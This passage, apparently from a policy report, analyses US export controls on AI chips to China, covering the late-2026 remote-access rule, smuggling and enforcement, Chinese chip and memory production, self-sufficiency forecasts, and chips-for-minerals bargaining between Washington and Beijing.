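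The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to ChinaTalk, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. BIS can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Until November 2026, BIS let companies rent chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers, so the allegation that would break the older rules is that chips were physically moved to China.

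A smaller case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, less than 1% of the compute in Epoch AI's list.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS answered the rental problem with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November while the public could still comment on it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, significant computing power to a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips the customer can use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

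12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A little over 200 of Nvidia's B300 chips would reach the limit, which is low by the standards of AI training. A cluster the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3 would reach 2.7 times the limit.

As in the older rules for direct sales, a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that facilities that share work over a network count as one data centre. If a data centre cannot or will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. The licence requirement still applies after delivery, so an operator that bought chips for local clients needs a licence before it turns them over to a large Chinese tenant.

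Data centres that already serve such tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case and has not said which factors will decide them.

To curb smuggling, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for all advanced chips sent to five more countries it considers likely smuggling routes, including Malaysia and Singapore. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in its export rules. The rule also makes it harder for foundries and packagers to clear a Chinese designer's chips without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a *Financial Times* report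 that ChinaTalk cites.

### What the rule leaves open

The largest exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. The same chips can switch between running these systems and training a language model within a day, and companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba do both kinds of work. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is probably ByteDance. Chris McGuire, whose production estimates Anthropic relies on, warned that a broad reading would make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

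The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese firm can apparently still rent computing power in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. If BIS does not, King's calculation about American cloud capacity indicates how much computing power Chinese firms could still rent.

The rule's legal basis is weaker than its wording suggests. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already barred these rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable and National Law Review mocks it. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant this power. A data-centre operator facing a penalty could quote BIS's own guidance in its defence. BIS may also lack enthusiasm for the rule. BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security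 Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

Closing off rented computing may also lead to more smuggling. Industry officials told Mint that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China.

Early signs suggest the rule is having an effect. A day after it began, the Malaysian arm of the data-centre operator Damac gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* relays reports that rental capacity in Asia now exceeds demand and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed its releases for lack of chips. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, but much of that lag would come from American laboratories' defences against distillation. The rule is only weeks old and developers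 trained the current models before it existed, so it can hardly explain how good they are.

### Inspectors, licences and location checks

In 2025, BIS had eight export-control officers abroad to check that chips were where their buyers said they were. Only one was in Southeast Asia, in Singapore. The total should reach 20 by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand, and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money.

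Rented clusters are easier to inspect than smuggled chips. ChinaTalk finds that about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor. Inspectors can visit these sites, and the owners have an incentive to cooperate because being put on the Entity List would cut them off from new chips. But inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location whose program is running on it, so BIS depends on the operator's customer records. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others, so checks by individual providers work poorly unless the providers share information.

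Licensing lets BIS decide on exports before the chips ship. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, roughly as much compute as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. But its slowness hurts other applicants, because the rule will add about a hundred applications a year.

Chips could also report their own location. In one common method, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

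distance ≤ 100 km × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 6 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. China's coast is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay it as easily as distance can.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could show which country a chip is in. The feature is optional, and buyers who intend to divert chips have no reason to choose it. Nvidia opposes legislation that would require location checks and the reporting of diversion. Reuters reported in late November that one such bill, the Chip Security Act, may be added to the annual defence bill. Like the MATCH Act, it lapses if the outgoing Congress does not pass it. A legal requirement would make smuggling riskier, because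 a chip that stopped reporting its location would at least prompt an inspection. It would not affect rentals, because rented chips stay where they are permitted to be.

Stronger technical checks, such as meters built into chips to record how much computing the chips do, are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

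### How tight enforcement has to be

The controls do not have to stop every chip to slow China down. Suppose that a channel supplies a share c of China's compute, that enforcement stops a share s of it, and that Chinese compute otherwise grows by a factor of g each year. The loss sets China back by

delay = −ln(1 − s × c) / ln(g)

years. With c at 24% and every rental stopped, the delay is two months if Chinese compute grows fivefold a year, the rate used earlier for the largest training runs. IFP's forecast for 2027 implies that China's total compute grows only 1.9-fold, and at that rate the delay is five months. If a third of the displaced chips then reached China through smuggling, the five months would shrink to about three.

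ChinaTalk's model gives a larger effect. By the end of 2028, each further 10% of China's rentals that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, where rentals make up more of the total. At that rate, stopping about half of the rentals would produce the six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title. Neither calculation has a threshold below which enforcement is useless. The historian Chris Miller told the *Journal* that the rule would be a big shift given "at least half-hearted enforcement".

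A few months matter if the lead is short. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that Chinese models lag by about six and a half months and quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, saying that "every month counts".

Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead is much harder to meet. Halving both smuggling and rental would add 2 to 5 months to the present lag, bringing it to 8 to 11 months. Ending both would bring it to between 11 and 18 months. These totals are probably too high, because Chinese developers can offset part of a compute shortage with better algorithms and distillation. Reaching even the lower end of Anthropic's range would therefore require nearly complete enforcement.

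If both channels closed completely, China would also lose 46% of its capacity to serve users, even if its best model fell only a few months further behind. A coalition therefore has more reason to pursue every smuggled server if it worries mainly about how many AI systems a rival can deploy than if it worries about whose best model is ahead.

The effect also depends on how long the rule is kept in place and enforced. ChinaTalk's estimate runs to the end of 2028, and most of the compute at stake is capacity that Chinese companies have not yet rented. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, since Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Megaspeed was still under investigation. A few generous licences in February 2027 could restore much of what the rule took away.

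## How fast China can replace foreign chips and equipment

Chinese firms supplied about 1.65 million, or 41%, of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their share rose to about 64%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. Bank analysts expect domestic suppliers to fill most of the market by 2028. Filling the Chinese market is a much easier goal than matching American computing power, and people who disagree about how long the controls will work often have different goals in mind.

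### Huawei's processors

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. It shipped 812,000 in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000, and Cambricon and Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped another 572,000.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 still puts Nvidia six percentage points ahead, though Xu may be right about the months since. IDC's count is puzzling because it implies that roughly 680,000 Nvidia chips reached China in a half-year when Nvidia officially shipped none. Smuggled chips or old stock could account for some of them.

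Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's. OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* gives the newest generation, the Ascend 950, a peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Under the US export-control formula, its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 500 × 8, or 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh of the B300's. The training version, the 950DT, has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35. Huawei's weakness is therefore mainly in the processor, whose performance depends on the factory that makes it.

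Huawei plans to make up for this by putting more computing power into each chip, linking far more chips into one high-speed system and improving its software (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). It has brought its next training chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Software used to be a serious obstacle because most AI programs relied on Nvidia's tools. Huawei's chip-design arm thinks this barrier has fallen in the past 18 months, and DeepSeek has released tools that help other developers use Ascend. Somala and Bye still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

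### Printing fine lines with older machines

SMIC makes Ascend processors on its N+2 process, which is roughly comparable with TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, introduced in 2018. It has begun to make phone processors on a denser successor, N+3. Names such as "7-nanometre" label a generation and no longer give the size of any part of the chip.

SMIC prints lines this fine by exposing each layer several times on its DUV machines. A chipmaker can avoid some of those exposures by using a thin film. It prints one set of lines, coats their sides with the film and removes the originals, leaving two narrower lines of film for each line printed. This halves the half-pitch from about 43 nanometres to about 21, and a second round brings it to about 11, close to what an EUV machine prints in one pass. Further exposures then cut the lines to length.

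TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines, so nobody doubts that the method works. The difficulty is that every pass must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Suppose a process would yield 80% with EUV machines, and that doing without them adds 34 steps, each of which spoils 2% of the chips. The yield is then

0.80 × 0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.40

which is about what industry insiders report for SMIC. The step count and the loss per step are invented, but they show how small errors add up. If the extra passes also halve the number of wafers a machine can finish, the machine contributes only a quarter as many working chips.

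Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, accepts that China must keep using DUV machines because it cannot get EUV ones, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei hopes to get round this limit with a design technique it calls LogicFolding, and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. TSMC plans to start producing 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028, so Huawei would be about three years behind even if it hit this very ambitious target.

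### Which part limits output

A factory needs both processors and memory to finish an AI chip, so the scarcer of the two sets the output:

chips = the smaller of (W × D × Y / P) and (M / S)

W is the number of wafers per year, D is the number of processors on each wafer, Y is the yield, and P is the number of processors in each finished chip. M is the number of usable HBM stacks, and S is the number of stacks in each chip.

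Epoch AI estimates the number of Huawei chips in 2026 at 1.5 million. If each chip contains two processors, as the Ascend 910C does, and a wafer holds 60 processors, of which 40% work, Huawei needs 1.5 million × 2 / (60 × 0.4) = 125,000 processor wafers a year, or about 10,400 a month.

Whether that is a lot depends on which estimate of SMIC's capacity is right. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* puts its capacity for advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month in 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. On that estimate, Huawei needs about a sixth of SMIC's advanced output in 2026, and SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else. Morgan Stanley's figures, reported in Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*, are far lower. The bank counted 8,000 wafers a month in 2023 for processes of 12 nanometres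 and below, and forecasts 20,000 by 2027, 42,000 by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, with yields reaching about 50%. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI* dates the 8,000 figure to 2025 instead. If that date is right, Huawei's needs in 2026 would exceed what all of China could make in 2025, and wafers would be nearly as scarce as memory.

Most of the recent evidence suggests that memory is the main constraint on China's AI chip production. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* identified foundry capacity and advanced packaging as the main bottlenecks of 2025, but by September 2026 Epoch AI considered the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to be the constraint on Huawei. It estimated that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, compared with just under 4% in 2026 using memory from every available source. By those figures, about three-quarters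 of the computing power Huawei ships in 2026 depends on smuggled memory, slower substitutes or a stockpile of foreign memory that will run out.

Prices also suggest that supply is short. Xataka's *Los chips chinos para la IA*, relaying a Reuters report, describes Chinese chip designers buying HBM on a grey market at several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Huawei's 950DT will cost about $37,250, roughly 20% to 50% more than the company quoted two months earlier. The price of its older 910C has risen from 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. When demand exceeds supply like this, more orders raise prices but do little to increase output.

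### Memory

CXMT is China's main hope for making its own HBM. It has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with Huawei-branded HBM but has not said who makes the memory.

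A low yield is normal for a firm that is learning to stack memory, and it can improve quickly. In a stack of eight layers, one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has an 82% chance of being good, the stack works 20% of the time (0.82⁸). At 90% a layer, it works 43% of the time, and at 95%, 66%. CXMT could therefore triple its output of usable stacks by fixing its bonding and testing, without buying another machine. It also plans to move 20% of its ordinary memory capacity to HBM, according to OhmyNews. The company is good at ordinary memory, and *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that it began mass production of its fifth generation in September.

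*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, goes further and expects China to be self-sufficient in memory by 2027 or 2028. It says CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, one generation newer than HBM3, and will follow with HBM4 in 2027. The reports from late 2026 do not fit this, since a company that can use only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is unlikely to be shipping the next generation. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease gradually as Chinese production grows through 2030, after which something other than memory will limit Huawei. That limit will presumably be what SMIC can print without EUV machines.

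### Chinese machines

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, their strongest fields. The comparison slightly overstates their strength because KLA is mostly an inspection company, and Applied Materials or Lam Research would be a harder test. Still, SMIC needs many etching and deposition machines for its repeated exposures, and being able to buy them in China helps.

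Lithography is much further behind. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that in July 2026 China began producing its first immersion DUV machines and moving them towards limited commercial use. James puts the target at five machines a year, while ASML makes about 130. At five a year, China would need about 68 years to replace the roughly 340 DUV machines already in its factories.

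AI chips need only a small part of China's lithography. On the round numbers used earlier, one DUV machine handles 30,000 finished wafers a year, so five would handle 150,000, more than the 125,000 Huawei needs for its 2026 output. A year's production of Chinese machines could therefore make all the wafers for Huawei's Ascend programme if they ran as fast and as accurately as ASML's. They almost certainly do not yet, and repeated patterning demands accuracy. In The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean lithography specialist, says that China announced a DUV machine with great fanfare a few years ago and that he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

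### The EUV prototype

An EUV machine fires a laser at microscopic droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second. The hot tin gives off EUV light. Most materials, including glass, absorb this light, so the machine uses extremely precise mirrors to guide it to the wafer. A commercial machine has to do this all day with very few stoppages.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype generates EUV light but has not made a working chip. Beijing wants it to produce chips in 2028, but people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic. The wider effort involves Huawei, toolmakers, research institutes and thousands of engineers.

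In a separate project, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source in October 2026 that it says produces more than 15 watts and can run for over 100 hours. Commercial machines produce more than 600 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Langdao seems to measure the light at the tin itself, while ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost. Langdao did not switch the source on at the display, and nobody outside the company has checked its figures.

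Langdao claims a 15-watt EUV source, which would put it about where ASML's suppliers were between 2007, when ASML's demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts, and 2012, when an early production model delivered 11. ASML introduced sources in the 250-watt class for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. If Langdao took the same 6 to 12 years, it would reach that level between 2032 and 2038. Chinese engineers might go faster because they know that the approach works and some of them have done it before, or slower because ASML had the best suppliers in the world and Langdao has to find or build its own. Experts quoted by The Tribune doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade.

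Ahn suspects that some of these announcements are meant to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless and should be lifted. Another Korean engineer, Kim Hyung-joon, points out that state-funded projects must show results to keep their funding.

### The forecasts for 2028

A widely repeated claim is that local suppliers could meet up to 90% of China's demand for AI chips by 2028. Two forecasts by financial analysts come closest to it. UBS expects the domestic share of the market to reach 83% in 2027 and 88% in 2028, according to World Journal's summary of its November 2026 report. Bernstein forecasts 93% for 2028, according to a summary that gotodistance posted to a defence forum in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* reports Bernstein's general conclusion that supply may pass demand by 2028.

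Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers can provide $19 billion worth of AI chips in 2026, about half of the $37 billion demand. By 2028 it expects supply of $91 billion and demand of $88 billion, which gives the much-quoted figure of 104% self-sufficiency.

| Analyst | Domestic share of China's AI chip market | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, earlier forecast | 55% in 2027 | Bernstein |
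| Bernstein, 2026 | 93% in 2028 | gotodistance |
| UBS, November 2026 | 83% in 2027, 88% in 2028 | World Journal |
| TrendForce, 2026 | nearly 90% in 2026, for high-end chips | Tom's Hardware |
| Morgan Stanley | 76% in 2030 | Index.vn |

The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* gives a slightly lower Morgan Stanley figure of 70% by the end of the decade. ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* reports that JPMorgan expects domestic shipments to grow from about 1 million units in 2025 to 5 million in 2028.

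These shares depend on how many sales foreign firms have lost as well as on how much China can make. If Beijing banned every foreign chip, the domestic share would rise to 100%, but China would have less computing power than before. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, predicted in December 2025 that Chinese chips would take about half of the high-end market in 2026, and later raised this to nearly 90%. It expects Chinese shipments to grow by more than 83%, but much of the rest of the rise in share comes from Nvidia nearly disappearing from the market. In IDC's figures, the Chinese share similarly rose from 41% to 64% while the whole market stayed at about 4 million chips a year.

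A share of sales also leaves out the chips China already has or rents abroad. In October, before Washington restricted rentals, IFP forecast that about 65% of China's computing power in 2027 would come from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews. UBS expects Chinese firms to account for 83% of chip sales in China that year. Both forecasts can be right, because IFP counts smuggled and rented chips, while UBS counts what companies in China buy.

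China could meet all of its own demand and still remain far behind. Bernstein forecasts that the entire Chinese market will be $88 billion in 2028, only a little more than Microsoft alone invested in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei may still produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year if it has to rely on Chinese memory. Nvidia keeps improving its chips and selling more of them, so Huawei has to grow faster than Nvidia to close the gap at all.

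Morgan Stanley expects Chinese chip supply to meet "core sovereignty needs" around 2028, according to GMT8 Press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs*. This is a more cautious forecast than the headlines suggest. The phrase presumably covers the government, the army and essential industries, which is a smaller target than the training runs of every Chinese laboratory. In *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025), Oxford Economics considers full self-sufficiency unlikely soon, because the goal now covers machines and materials as well as chips.

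The official targets may also be too optimistic. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025, and China missed that target by a wide margin. Chinese municipalities now aim for 70% self-sufficiency in AI chips by 2027, with Beijing aiming for 100%, according to Peddie's *Chinese AI GPU needs and ambitions*.

### Why Beijing turns Nvidia away

China could have bought more foreign chips than it has. In the summer of 2025 officials warned companies against the H20, and that September they barred the large technology firms from buying Nvidia chips. When Washington agreed to allow H200 sales to China, Beijing was already pushing companies towards domestic suppliers and considering limits on imports, according to KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*. The Business Times reports that American officials called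 the number of Nvidia processors shipped since then "trivial". Hindustan Times describes the H200 as effectively blocked, though many are said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong and could trickle in if the shortage worsens.

China still seems short of AI chips, despite its 2025 ban on buying American ones. Xu admits that Huawei cannot meet demand even at home, and Alibaba's chief executive has warned that his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. The commentary *High stakes in the U.S.-China AI chip race* interprets the ban as a sign that China no longer needs American chips, and mentions a DeepSeek model trained on 1,000 Huawei processors. But if the government believed China had enough chips, it would not need to forbid companies to buy better ones.

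The more likely explanation is that Beijing fears dependence more than a few years of shortage. Xu makes the same argument for Huawei's customers, saying that its chips are slower than imported ones but their supply is guaranteed. According to The Business Times, Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks Jensen Huang's public arguments for selling to China alerted Beijing to the risk of dependence, which would have weakened the case for sales.

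Chinese companies themselves still want to buy foreign chips, as ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for H200s show. In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese technology executives said they expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30%, which would still leave more than half for foreign chips.

### Whether the controls speed China up

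Critics of the controls think they have given China the push it lacked to replace foreign chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole domestic supply chain as evidence that Washington cannot stop Chinese firms or even slow them much. Bernstein's analysts, who have no stake in the policy argument, wrote that the controls gave Chinese vendors a "unique opportunity" because they no longer had to compete with the best foreign chips.

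The mechanism is plausible, because a Chinese cloud company with free access to Nvidia's chips had little reason to spend months adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Once it lost that access, it bought from Huawei, and its orders and complaints helped Huawei improve. State money followed, with a planned five-year data-centre programme of 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) that is to use local suppliers for at least 80% of its technology. Engineers also moved to domestic projects, including the ASML veterans in Shenzhen and the DeepSeek staff who write software for Ascend.

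The state chip fund dates from 2014, so Anthropic is right that the controls did not start Beijing's effort, but they may have enlarged it. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round, the only one since the October 2022 controls, was about as large as the first two together. Some of the increase would have come anyway, as the industry grew and needed more expensive factories, but the timing is at least consistent with the critics' view that the controls spurred China's effort.

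Studies of firms partly support the critics. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), the economist Réka Juhász used the Napoleonic Wars as a natural experiment. The fighting cut off some parts of France from British cotton yarn more than others, and she found that the regions more cut off built more mechanised spinning capacity. This is the best evidence that losing a superior foreign product can help a domestic industry grow. However, unlike SMIC, French spinners could get the machines they needed.

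Evidence from China is more mixed. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (2021), used patents from both countries to measure how far their technologies had diverged in each field. Where they diverged, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value. The data predate the 2022 controls and show an association, not the effect of any particular rule.

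*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the New York Fed and elsewhere, tracks American suppliers after Washington put their Chinese customers under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end relations with Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, so Chinese firms that Washington had not named also went looking for new suppliers. The affected American companies lost about $130 billion in market value, and the researchers found no sign that these companies replaced the lost customers at home or in friendly countries. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that the restrictions "appear to have spurred domestic technological substitution", though a substitute can be worse than the original.

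The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment probably slow China more than the ban on chips helps it. The chip ban gives Huawei more customers, but the other controls limit its ability to supply them. If the coalition had banned only chips, the critics would probably be right that it had strengthened a rival. In late 2026 Huawei has more orders than it can fill and prices are rising, so more demand does little to speed it up, while another source of HBM would help at once.

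Since Washington agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China, Beijing's own restrictions have kept the Chinese market for Huawei. Lifting the American chip ban would therefore remove little of the protection that critics say the ban gave Huawei, at least while Beijing keeps its present policy.

The critics' case is stronger over a longer period. Each year that SMIC uses Chinese etching machines, the companies that make them improve, and some of those companies would never have had such a customer if American machines were still on sale. Equipment controls may slow Chinese output in the 2020s and speed up Chinese toolmaking in the 2030s, though the size of the second effect is still very uncertain.

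### How long each kind of denial lasts

Chinese makers will probably meet most domestic demand for finished chips, measured in units, between 2028 and 2030. Doing so by 2028 would require both the growth Bernstein forecasts and a rapid improvement in memory, and either may fall short. Even after Chinese makers meet most demand, withholding Nvidia's best chips should keep reducing China's total computing power into the early 2030s at least, because Huawei's chips will still be slower than Nvidia's and fewer in number.

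**Memory.** China's HBM shortage should end between 2028 and 2030. It is the tightest constraint today but could also loosen soonest, because a modest gain in the quality of each layer multiplies the number of usable stacks. Large-scale smuggling or permission to buy foreign HBM would end the shortage earlier.

**Lithography.** Denying China EUV machines will probably constrain its chipmaking until at least the early 2030s, and quite possibly until the late 2030s. Beijing's 2028 target is for the first working chips from a Chinese EUV machine, and it would take years more to develop one that a factory can run around the clock. It is harder to estimate how long denying DUV machines would constrain China. It can keep using the machines it has, and Chinese replacements might be good enough for AI chips around 2030, or sooner if the coalition keeps servicing the old ones.

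Amodei expected the critical period for AI to end by 2030 at the latest. If he is right, all three kinds of denial will last about as long as the coalition needs. If AI becomes decisive in the mid-2030s, the coalition may have little left to withhold by then except EUV machines.

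## Chips and minerals in US-China bargaining, 2025 and 2026

As long as China is short of AI chips, the United States can use them to bargain. Since April 2025, Washington has restricted and released chips several times while negotiating with Beijing, and China has done the same with minerals that American factories need. In these exchanges Washington has obtained mineral licences, soybean purchases and payments to the US Treasury. No published deal trades chips for a Chinese commitment on AI safety.

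### The minerals China can withhold

In December 2024, a day after Washington placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and began checking graphite buyers more strictly. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, germanium in infrared optics, antimony in ammunition and flame retardants, and graphite in batteries. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony.

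China's position in rare earths is about as strong. Several of these 17 metals are used in the powerful magnets inside electric motors, missiles and disk drives. Other countries have the ores, but China refines about 90% of the world's supply, the International Energy Agency estimates. Other countries gave up refining because separating the metals from one another is difficult and dirty work.

These minerals cost little compared with the goods made with them. In 2024 economists at the Geological Survey estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, roughly a hundredth of one per cent of its output. Some minerals also got past the December ban, much as some chips get past the chip controls. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply in the months after the ban, which suggests Chinese antimony was reaching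 the United States through other countries. Rare earth magnets gave China much more leverage, because a factory cannot finish a car that lacks even one small magnet.

### The H20 and the first rare earth shortage

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly all US trading partners. China responded within days by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The same month, BIS told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The H20 could do about 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100 but had faster memory, so it was good at running trained models.

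Negotiators met in Geneva in May and agreed to cut tariffs that had passed 100% on both sides. China was still slow to issue rare earth licences, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets. In late May Washington stopped American companies from selling chip design software to China. After more talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its licences, and in early July Washington lifted the software ban, about five weeks after imposing it.

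Later in July Nvidia said that Washington would license the H20 after all. American officials gave conflicting reasons. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told senators in June that nobody was exchanging chips for rare earths, but in July he called the H20 a negotiating chip, and Lutnick said it was part of the agreement on magnets. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits Jensen Huang's personal lobbying. These explanations may all be partly true, but if Huang's lobbying was decisive, Washington would have released the H20 even without faster rare earth licences.

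In August the government also asked for 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China. Bessent presented this as a model for other companies, according to Fortune (2025), but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had only stated an "expectation" and had published no regulation.

The share turned out to be worth very little. Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology angered officials in Beijing, who told companies not to buy the H20. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, the large orders never came and H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million, 15 per cent of which is about $7.5 million.

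### October 2025 and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies on it. Ten days later China greatly widened its rare earth controls. It claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, much as the United States claims authority over foreign chips under its foreign direct product rule. It also introduced case-by-case review for exports of rare earths used to make advanced chips. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff.

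Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and withdrew most of this. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended its October rare earth rules for a year, paused the December 2024 ban until 27 November 2026, and promised to buy soybeans and act against exports of fentanyl ingredients. China kept its April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths and its ban on supplying the American armed forces.

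The deal did not cover the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023. Each side mostly gave up measures it had imposed within the previous year, and the affiliates rule and the October rare earth rules were no more than five weeks old.

### The H200 for a 25% charge

Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan. He wrote that he had told Xi, who had "responded positively", but neither government announced a Chinese concession in return. The stated price was the 25% payment to the US government.

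Under the arrangement, Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25% import tariff, and then sends them on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why Nvidia routes them this way.

Officials defended the sales on commercial grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia makes the same case for selling, and the argument does not depend on concessions from Beijing.

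### Licences, shipments and chips in use

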